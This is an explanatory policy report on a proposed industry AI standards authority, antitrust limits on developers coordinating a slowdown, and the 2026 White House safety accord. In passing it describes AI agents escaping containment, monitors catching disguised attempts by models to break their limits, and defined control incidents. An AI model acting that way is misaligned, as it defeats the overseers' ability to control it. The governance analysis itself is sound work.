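CAISI's troubles make the doubt reasonable. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the centre was thought to have lost influence in fights over which part of the government should lead on AI. The administration had earlier replaced its original choice for director because he once worked for Anthropic. It might therefore not readily accept test results from a body that Anthropic helps to fund.

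A sensible division would give CAISI the tests that depend on secret government knowledge, such as whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon. Private testers can't easily get that knowledge, and the government has good reasons not to share it. The authority could test how AI agents behave, which requires a lot of computing power and people who know the latest models, but few state secrets. Hassabis's essay roughly supports this division, because he wanted the authority to work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on anything involving national security.

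Without such an agreement, a developer might have to submit the same model to both CAISI and the authority and answer similar questions from each. Testing twice could still be worthwhile if the two teams designed their tests independently, since one team will notice things the other missed. It would be much less useful if the authority only reran CAISI's tests with more computers.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

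The authority would choose benchmarks, and a model that scored high enough on them would need an evaluation. 李 reports that the group did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, although these developers could come under the standards later if their models crossed the threshold.

Which models must be tested depends on whether the threshold stays fixed or rises with the leading model. Suppose the leading model scores 100, a trailing developer's model scores 85, and both gain 15 points a year. If the threshold is fixed at 95, the trailing developer's model reaches it after eight months. If the authority instead keeps the threshold 5 points below the leader, the trailing developer's model never reaches it. After a year that model scores 100 and is still exempt from testing, although the authority considered the leader's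 model dangerous enough to test at the same score.

Hassabis wanted the thresholds to keep pace with AI's progress, which could mean either arrangement. He also told Axios that within 18 months open models might have the abilities that worried him in cyberattacks and in biological and nuclear weapons. A threshold that rises with the most capable model would exempt those open models. It would spare small developers the cost of testing, but a model doesn't become safer when someone else builds a more capable one.

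Membership rules were also undecided. A company whose models needed testing might not be a member, and so might have to follow standards it had no vote on. Critics of the plan worried that this would happen to developers of open models in particular. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel".

### Who would run it

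The working group had discussed several well-known people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. According to Prothom Alo, the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar about the chief executive's job. They had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer have been under consideration.

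A chief executive with friends in Washington would help the authority act as a broker, which it would need to do for the government to recognise its tests. Both possible scientific advisers already have roles that the authority would affect. Beth Barnes runs METR, an evaluator that would presumably want the authority to qualify it. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Few people understand these tests well, so if the authority refused everyone with such ties, it might find no competent advisers. It could still require advisers to stay out of decisions about their own organisations.

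### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses people who work in the industry and resolves disputes. Its authority comes from federal law, which distinguishes it from a trade association.

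In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC and discipline their own members. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must now join one such association, FINRA, which was formed in a merger in 2007. Its by-laws give people from outside the industry more board seats than people from inside it. Its examiners inspect firms and can demand their records. If a firm breaks the rules, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules.

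Hassabis proposed to copy some of this at once and some of it later. The plan reported in September copied less.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The planned authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | Federal oversight, with compulsory testing to follow | None reported |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade for the public | Voluntary at first, then a pass needed for US release | Undecided |
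| Board | More public than industry members | Majority independent | No reported rule |
| Checks | Inspections and power to demand records | Tests up to 30 days before release | Support for outside tests; its own tests undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not set out |
| Government oversight | SEC | Federal, agency not named | None |
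| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | No reported fee scheme |

The table's description of the board as having an independent majority comes from Axios's account. In the essay, Hassabis promised only that it would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

### Why leaving matters more than fines

The missing legal basis affects most of the other rows. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $100 million by skipping a round of tests and releasing a model early, and the authority catches half of the companies that do this. The fine must exceed $200 million to make cheating unprofitable. But a company can leave a voluntary body, and will do so if the fine exceeds the value of membership. If membership is worth $30 million to the company, mostly in reputation, the authority can't collect more than that, and the expected penalty for cheating is at most $15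 million.

A broker can't escape FINRA this way, because leaving would mean giving up most of its business. Compulsory membership therefore brings in unwilling firms and also makes the penalties work on firms that joined willingly and later changed their minds.

The authority could get some of this power by contract. Members might pay a large deposit when they join and forfeit it if they cheat or leave, much as IAPS suggested for incident reporting. In the example, a deposit of just over $170 million would put more than $200 million at stake. Members could also agree to give notice before leaving or to let inspectors see certain records, and a court could enforce these terms. It is unclear whether any developer would sign such a contract.

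No contract among members can bind a company that refuses to join, and the authority could not stop such a company from releasing its model. It could publish a warning, but customers, insurers and officials might ignore it. The SEC would not have solved this by itself, since its legal powers cover the securities business. A president can order an agency to cooperate with a standards body, but forcing AI developers to obey one would probably have required an act of Congress.

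American courts are also wary of giving private bodies too much power. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. If the authority gained the power to put a developer out of business, it would probably need a government agency to oversee it, which the companies' September plan does not include.

### FINRA's own record

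Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low. He says some large firms find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then than to follow the rules. An AI developer could easily reach the same conclusion if it expected to earn far more than the fine from an early release.

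The most specific complaint is about FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", which would warn investors away from them. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not label any firm in the first year it had this power, although SLCG identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding the regulator lax, and FINRA may have had information about the 13 that SLCG lacked, but labelling no firms at all is still hard to defend.

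These criticisms don't prove that investors would be better off without FINRA, because nearly every broker has to belong and researchers therefore have no good comparison group, as with INPO. They do show that a regulator can be reluctant to use its powers against the firms that fund it, even with compulsory membership, a board with a public majority and an agency overseeing it. A voluntary authority would also start out funded by the industry, but without those protections.

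### The case for going ahead anyway

Supporters' best argument is that nobody else was doing the job. The draft order had stalled, CAISI had lost its director, and on 14 September Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes". A weak body that starts work in 2027 could do more good than a strong one that Congress never creates. Congress could also build on its work, because lawmakers find it easier to require tests that already exist.

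Expertise is another reason. The people who know how to test frontier models mostly work for developers or a handful of evaluators, and the government would struggle to match their pay. Hassabis wanted substantial industry funding so that the body could hire such people and run tests on a large scale. The Frontier Model Forum's budget would cover little of that hiring or testing.

The argument from speed is more mixed. A private body can change its tests every quarter, faster than legislation can change. But David Robinson, who recently left a senior role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026) that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". At that rate, a 30-day review could take up much of a model's time at the frontier, and developers would be under pressure to shorten the review. Robinson also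 thought self-policing was "no substitute for hard law".

### The case against

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical argument for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear, precise plan for making it mandatory, along with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. This seems to be the most useful criticism, because it concerns what the plan lost between July and September. Hassabis had said that compulsory testing could follow quickly once the tests worked, but with no agency involved, nobody has promised to judge whether they work or to act on the result.

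Brookings (2026) made a similar point after the G7 summit in June, where heads of government met the leaders of the main AI companies. It urged governments to accept an offer of AI standards but make it enforceable. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and wanted binding international rules instead of voluntary ones.

Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and preparing to go public. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down, but it would also benefit if they did. This matters even without bad faith, because if the leaders write the tests, they will tend to know more about passing them and to regard their own habits as good practice.

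李 reports a different doubt from an unnamed person who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work. This person thought that setting up such an organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body as their response to public worry. Most other critics of the plan were outsiders. This is still one anonymous opinion, and the Forum did produce an information-sharing agreement, though outsiders can't tell what came of it.

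### Why found a second body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had the Frontier Model Forum, and could have given it more money and new tasks. They don't appear to have publicly explained why they preferred a new organization, but their situation suggests some reasons.

One explanation is that the forum has six members, and three companies can agree sooner than six. Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the draft order, so Meta might have resisted turning the forum into something like a regulator. This doesn't explain why Microsoft, another founder of the forum, was missing from the reported working group, since Nadella had endorsed Hassabis's idea in July.

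A better reason is that the two sets of tasks conflict. An authority that wrote the reporting rules and approved the auditors would need to be able to say that a member had failed. If the same staff also ran the forum's confidential exchange, a developer would hesitate to tell them about a new jailbreak.

On this view, the forum would keep handling confidential warnings and early research into testing methods, and the authority would turn the methods that proved reliable into standards. The forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks is a good candidate. Members could test it privately and then pass it to the authority, which could require developers to publish their ratings.

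The forum and the authority could also each leave the hard work to the other, with the forum citing confidentiality and the authority citing its lack of power. SAFE, the confidential channel that Nvidia's alliance proposed, would add a third place to send incident reports, though SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in August that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the alliance. Warnings about the same attack could then be split among three channels with different members, and nobody would see that they were connected.

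The less flattering explanation is that starting a new organisation attracts more approval than reforming an old one. Giving the forum outside directors and a public rule for expelling members would have cost the companies little. They will have had a good reason to start again if the authority opens with published penalties and independent directors who can outvote them. But the former participant's doubt will look justified if it opens with a board of company employees and a promise to appoint advisers later.

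### Where the plan stood in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, the authority still appeared to be a plan. None of the three companies had announced its launch, a chief executive or a set of rules, and no major news outlet had confirmed that it was operating. The companies' reported target allowed for early 2027, so they were not yet late. Hassabis had hoped to have a body at work before the end of 2026, but that looked unlikely.

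By then, its founders were also asking for more than self-regulation. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", a line that thezvi considered conclusive in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

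Amodei's position is consistent with founding the authority, since a company can build a voluntary body while asking Congress for a compulsory one, but it leaves the authority's future uncertain. If Congress passes a law of the kind he wants, the authority could become the private half of a system like the one that governs brokers, or a federal agency could take over its work. If Congress does nothing, developers will be free to leave whenever they dislike a test result.

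## Competition law and the fear of a closed club, 2026

A standards authority run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to comply with competition law, which limits what rivals may agree on. The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Courts applying it treat some agreements as illegal whatever the companies' reasons, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Executives who make such agreements can go to prison.

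Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". They ask how much an agreement harms competition, what buyers gain from it, and whether the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

A shared test usually does well under this rule, because buyers learn more about the products and each company remains free to decide what to sell. A shared promise to delay a product takes a choice away from buyers. If six developers use the same test and one withholds its model, buyers can still go to the other five, but they can't get the new model from anyone if all six have promised to wait.

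Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. An American engineering society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Amodei's argument for slowing down is uncomfortably similar, since he thinks competition pushes developers to move faster than is safe. According to one expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the 1978 decision arguably stops officials from trading competition off against safety at all.

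David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. That doctrine allows rivals to accept a restriction that a larger, legitimate project reasonably needs.

### Ways to reduce the legal risk

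Congress gave standards bodies some protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason. If a body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work and later loses an antitrust lawsuit over it, it owes only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

To qualify under the act, a body has to be open, balance different interests, offer due process and appeals, and work by consensus. A working group of three companies probably wouldn't meet these conditions. The act also covers only the body, so it could protect the authority but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

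Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance and ask for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Courts may find this guidance persuasive, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that it governs only the agencies' own actions, so customers can still sue. One of the Chamber's experts wanted replies to be "prompt (!)". A letter that took a year would be little use to companies that release models every few months.

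Companies have the strongest antitrust protection when they share information about cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts them from antitrust law when they exchange technical signs of an attack or ways to defend against one. But Congress has extended the act only until 11 December 2026. The House's defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not started debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the act lapses, companies can still point to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

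European Union law similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. The European Commission's guidelines generally accept a standard if anyone affected can help set it, the procedure is transparent and compliance is voluntary. Clubic describes a case in which the Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars. They had worked together on cleaning exhaust fumes and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The Commission did not object to other parts of the project, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

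Fladgate records that in September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. Such an invitation does not exempt anyone from EU competition law.

### Exchanging a vulnerability report

In the easiest case, company A reports the hypothetical jailbreak from earlier, the false security audit, to five competitors. The warning is technical and concerns cyberattacks, and each recipient decides alone what to do about it. The 2014 statement and the 2015 act both appear to cover it.

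If the same trick got the model to help with a pathogen, the 2015 act might not apply, because it covers information about threats to computer systems. Courts would then apply the rule of reason, and company A would probably still be safe. Jonathan Kanter, who once ran the antitrust division, thinks legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption, because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

Company A could create a problem if it adds that it will postpone its launch until it has fixed the flaw. Its rivals would then know when to expect its next product and might relax their own schedules.

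Agreeing on a joint response is also riskier than exchanging information, such as a warning that an account looks fraudulent. If all six companies agreed not to serve the account's owner, a court might call that a boycott. That risk may explain the Frontier Model Forum's caution about countering model copying. In April 2026 the acting head of the antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, declined to comment on the companies' work against copying but said his office monitored collaboration in AI (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

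### Adopting a common test

Now suppose the six developers adopt the same test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and each decides for itself how to respond to its model's score. This is probably lawful too, because a shared test makes models easier to compare and avoids duplicated work.

The developers would be in trouble under competition law if they treated the common test as the most that any of them should do. Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the antitrust division, warns that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could lead to charges of quality fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. The carmakers had a similar agreement. A common test should therefore state explicitly that any developer may do more.

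Companies can also use a test to keep out a rival product. In 1980 an American fire-safety association considered approving plastic tubes for electrical wiring. Steel producers said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, which may have been a real danger, but they also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the tubes. The tubes lost by 394 votes to 390. Their manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in 1988.

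### Holding back a model that fails

An agreement to hold back models is much harder to defend. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails these tests, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once they are notified. They resume only after putting adequate precautions in place.

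The legal difficulty comes mainly from requiring other developers to pause when one developer's model fails. A company may always withhold its own model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in internal safety tests. But if OpenAI's failure also obliges Google to pause, Google's customers lose a product that may have passed every test.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme and treat antitrust law as one of the main obstacles. Applying the rules above gives roughly these risks:

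| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, if each developer really decides alone |
| Collective agreement | They have promised one another | High, because rivals have agreed to limit what they produce |
| Shared auditor | They have promised to pause if the auditor fails any participant's model | Still high, though the auditor can stop secrets from passing between rivals |
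| Legal duty | A law requires it | Low, because each developer is obeying the law |

Hiring one auditor does less to solve the antitrust problem than it appears to, because the developers have still agreed to stop together. A law would solve the problem, but the developers would first have to persuade Congress to pass it. Competitors can generally lobby for a law together legally.

A milder agreement would require each developer to delay only its own model until it passes a safety test. The developers could argue that this promise is ancillary, because buyers have little reason to trust a safety standard that nobody has to meet. Their argument would be stronger if the test measured a specific danger, an independent body graded the results, and the delay ended as soon as the developer fixed the fault. No court appears to have ruled on such an agreement for AI, so a careful company would ask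 for a review letter first.

How the companies describe their plans also matters. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the developers had limited their own options by talking about a slowdown, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output. The developers could have announced joint work on safety protocols instead, and let slower releases follow from it.

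### The request for a waiver

Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay of 12 September. He wrote that the government would not have to take part in the developers' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver from the FTC or the Justice Department could only promise that the agency itself would not sue. Only Congress can create an exemption that also stops customers from suing.

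OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one. Altman had already written that developers need not "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

The two companies may have disagreed less about the law than about what they wanted to discuss. The talks Lehane described appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a broad agreement to slow down, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Most of the lawyers who commented thought companies could already cooperate on safety without a waiver. Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate their pace, where a waiver would make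 a real difference.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected the same day. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington. He said this was his personal opinion, and The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he did not name Anthropic. He was worried about the combination, since regulation could keep new companies out and an exemption could let those already inside stop competing with one another.

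A month earlier Ferguson had called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). A coordinated slowdown would presumably make those releases less frequent.

Other critics were harsher. David Sacks, who had preferred an industry standards body to direct regulation in July, now called the request a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

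The Justice Department was friendlier. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust division, said that officials were considering whether to update their cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He added that any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one, but that none had asked (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*).

That seems to have changed quickly. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This went considerably further than the narrow waiver Amodei had described.

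Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed something smaller, an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. It would help with the vulnerability report, especially one about pathogens, but not with an agreement to hold back models. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The bill was stuck in the Senate in early November, so the proposal's prospects were unclear.

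Guidance looks likelier than a formal exemption. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of its experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. The agencies were already rewriting their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Neither agency appears to have issued new guidance on AI safety by early December.

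### Two inquiries and a lawsuit

The FTC's investigation of AI companies became public on 30 September. Ferguson opened it to examine unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post from that autumn, says the investigation covers what the companies disclosed about their escaped agents and how they contained them. It also says the agency planned to demand documents and testimony from METR as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation is not an antitrust case and does not concern cooperation between rivals, but if the post is right about METR, evaluators may become more careful about what they write down.

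The Justice Department's review concerns guidance. No public report suggests that the department is investigating the developers for agreeing to slow down.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of a subscription. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

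The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. This looks weak, because a court will want proof of an agreement, and executives can praise the same idea without committing themselves to anything. The subscribers would also have to show that they received less than they otherwise would have.

Even a weak case can frighten a company's lawyers. Suppose ten million subscribers each lost $20. Damages would be $200 million, tripled to $600 million, so a 5% chance of losing would carry an expected cost of $30 million before legal fees. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, listed the case among the quarter's developments. No court appears to have ruled on it by early December.

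### How a safety body could shut out competitors

Ferguson's warning applies to more than waivers, because a standards body could protect its founders without breaking any law. Suppose testing and auditing a model costs $10 million a year. Under the same rule, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 20% and may go out of business as a result.

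*Incumbent Advantage* makes a related complaint about the White House accord, whose safety teams, outside audits and board committees match structures the signatories already had. If Congress made such a list law, the signatories would comply immediately, while everyone else would have to start building these structures.

Developers of open-weight models may be unable to meet some standards at all. For example, a standard might require developers to monitor users' accounts for misuse and to withdraw a model that proves dangerous. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but an open-weight developer can't do either once people have downloaded the model, even if the model is harmless. The people writing the standard might not notice this problem if none of them has ever released an open-weight model.

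These developers are the competitors that the big American companies have most reason to fear. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Open-weight models are often cheaper, and customers can run them without a subscription. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the magazine that many of the big companies' views on safety were "very genuinely held", but that the companies were commercially vulnerable. That vulnerability is enough for the argument against them, because a founder who sincerely believes that cheap open models are dangerous will write much the same rules as one who only wants to be rid of them.

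Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the proposed cooperation to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the authority's founders had not settled its membership rules by September.

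### What would keep it open

Published membership criteria would partly address the fear of a closed club. The authority could state the capability score above which a model needs testing, offer membership and a vote to any developer whose model reaches it, and let developers appeal. It would need most of these features anyway to qualify for protection under the 2004 act. But open criteria don't help much if the founders choose the benchmarks before anyone else joins, so smaller and open-weight developers would need seats while the authority writes its first rules.

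Fees could rise with revenue, much as FS-ISAC, the banks' information-sharing centre, charges larger members more. Suppose the authority needs $30 million a year and its members have a combined revenue of $100 billion. If each pays in proportion to its revenue, the start-up with $50 million pays $15,000. It can afford that, but it still has its own $10 million bill for testing and audits. To reduce that bill, the fees would have to pay for the tests as well, so the largest developers would partly pay for testing their competitors.

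Supporters can also reply that most small developers would have no obligations, since the planned standards would apply only to models above a capability threshold. This is a good answer for a start-up that is years behind the leaders, but it is less reassuring for the best open-weight developers. If the threshold is fixed and Mozilla's estimate is right, their models would cross it about four months after the leaders' models did. They would at least benefit from the leaders having already found the mistakes in the tests.

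Standards that specify results instead of methods would be fairer to open models. Whoever runs a model, testers could try to strip out its safeguards and then measure how much it helps an attacker. Some open models would probably do badly, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. Those results would reflect danger rather than an attempt to exclude open models, but open-weight developers will be more likely to believe that if they helped design the test.

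If all this fails, an excluded developer can still go to court, as the maker of the plastic tubes did. A broad exemption from antitrust law could take that option away, so companies that want to reassure smaller competitors have a reason to ask instead for guidance, or for an exemption as narrow as the one Banks and Schiff proposed.

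## Government deadlines and laws around voluntary testing, September to December 2026

Competition law restricts what AI developers may promise one another, but it is much less restrictive when each makes the same promise to the government about its own safety controls. Six companies did so on 29 September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not listed.

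The accord runs to two pages and asks each company for four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release, and that keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the faults
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
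- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord is therefore itself a forum, with much the same task as the Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority.

It creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, though according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

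The promises could still have some legal effect. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the argument that the FTC could punish companies that break public commitments, because a company deceives its customers if it advertises a safeguard it doesn't have. A deception case would need a promise specific enough to show that the company broke it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is well placed to notice broken commitments because he and the director of national intelligence head the White House's AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

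### The dates set on 3 December

Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

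The FTC could easily check whether a company hired an auditor by December 31. The board committee commitment would be harder to check, because a company that aimed to hold a meeting and failed has arguably met that commitment.

The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, in which case six auditors would be checking against six different sets of standards. All the dates concern setting things up, and none is a deadline for finishing or publishing an audit, so a company could meet them all without anyone having tested a model.

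Some signatories may not have to change much. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's development and a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI says its decisions "may be" reviewed by an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee, so the accord would add something if it made reporting to them routine. OpenAI's larger changes included cutting frontier training off from the live internet and monitoring all internal use of models with tools, but it attributes these to the Hugging Face breach in July, not to the accord.

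The White House's AI task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control and accountability of models. If the 120 days began at that meeting, they end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the accord's last date. The task force will therefore have very little evidence about whether the accord works when it has to recommend what comes next.

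### What happens when each company picks its own auditor

Each signatory chooses its own auditor, who doesn't need a government licence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this an advantage because government licensing can be slow and rigid. Cato also expects audits to help courts tell recklessness from an unforeseeable accident.

The drawback is that outsiders can't compare the results. Suppose two companies' monitoring systems both catch 95% of a model's obvious attempts to break its limits and 60% of its disguised ones. One company's auditor tries equal numbers of each and finds that the system catches 77.5% overall. The other company's auditor tries nine obvious attempts for every disguised one and gets 91.5%. A reader of both reports would conclude that the second company is safer.

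Both auditors could be competent and honest. The problem gets worse if companies learn which auditor uses the easier test and hire that one, because auditors then have a reason to make their tests easier to keep clients.

A forum could reduce this problem by writing a short set of tests that every auditor runs in addition to its own. Auditors could also exchange clients from time to time. In the example, the stricter auditor would then give the second company 77.5% as well, which would show that the difference came from the test. The accord's regular meetings would be a natural place to agree on this, as would the Standards Authority, which planned to qualify auditors.

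### A government channel for near misses

The task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. A week later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. CAISI, which by then had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. An industry consortium commented on the draft, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

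A forum could borrow the practices' definition of a control incident, which occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition excludes actions caused by an outside attacker's instructions but can include an agent exploiting a weakness that came from human error. An agent that got out through a contractor's badly configured network would probably qualify, though it fits the Frontier Model Forum's own categories poorly.

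According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should meet any existing legal reporting duties, voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. The task force's "must" therefore appears stronger than anything in the agencies' document.

Developers may hesitate to use this channel because it involves the NSA, which kept the EternalBlue flaw secret. A company willing to tell its rivals about a new jailbreak might still not want to tell the NSA.

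### Laws that give auditors something to check

Several US laws and draft laws would make outside checks mandatory rather than voluntary. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about risks, and gives public bodies the means to verify it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks and argues that California still needs stronger ways to evaluate companies' claims.

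Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits, but the auditor only assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company that promised little can pass easily. For example, an auditor can hardly find a violation if the company wrote only that it "may consider" a pause.

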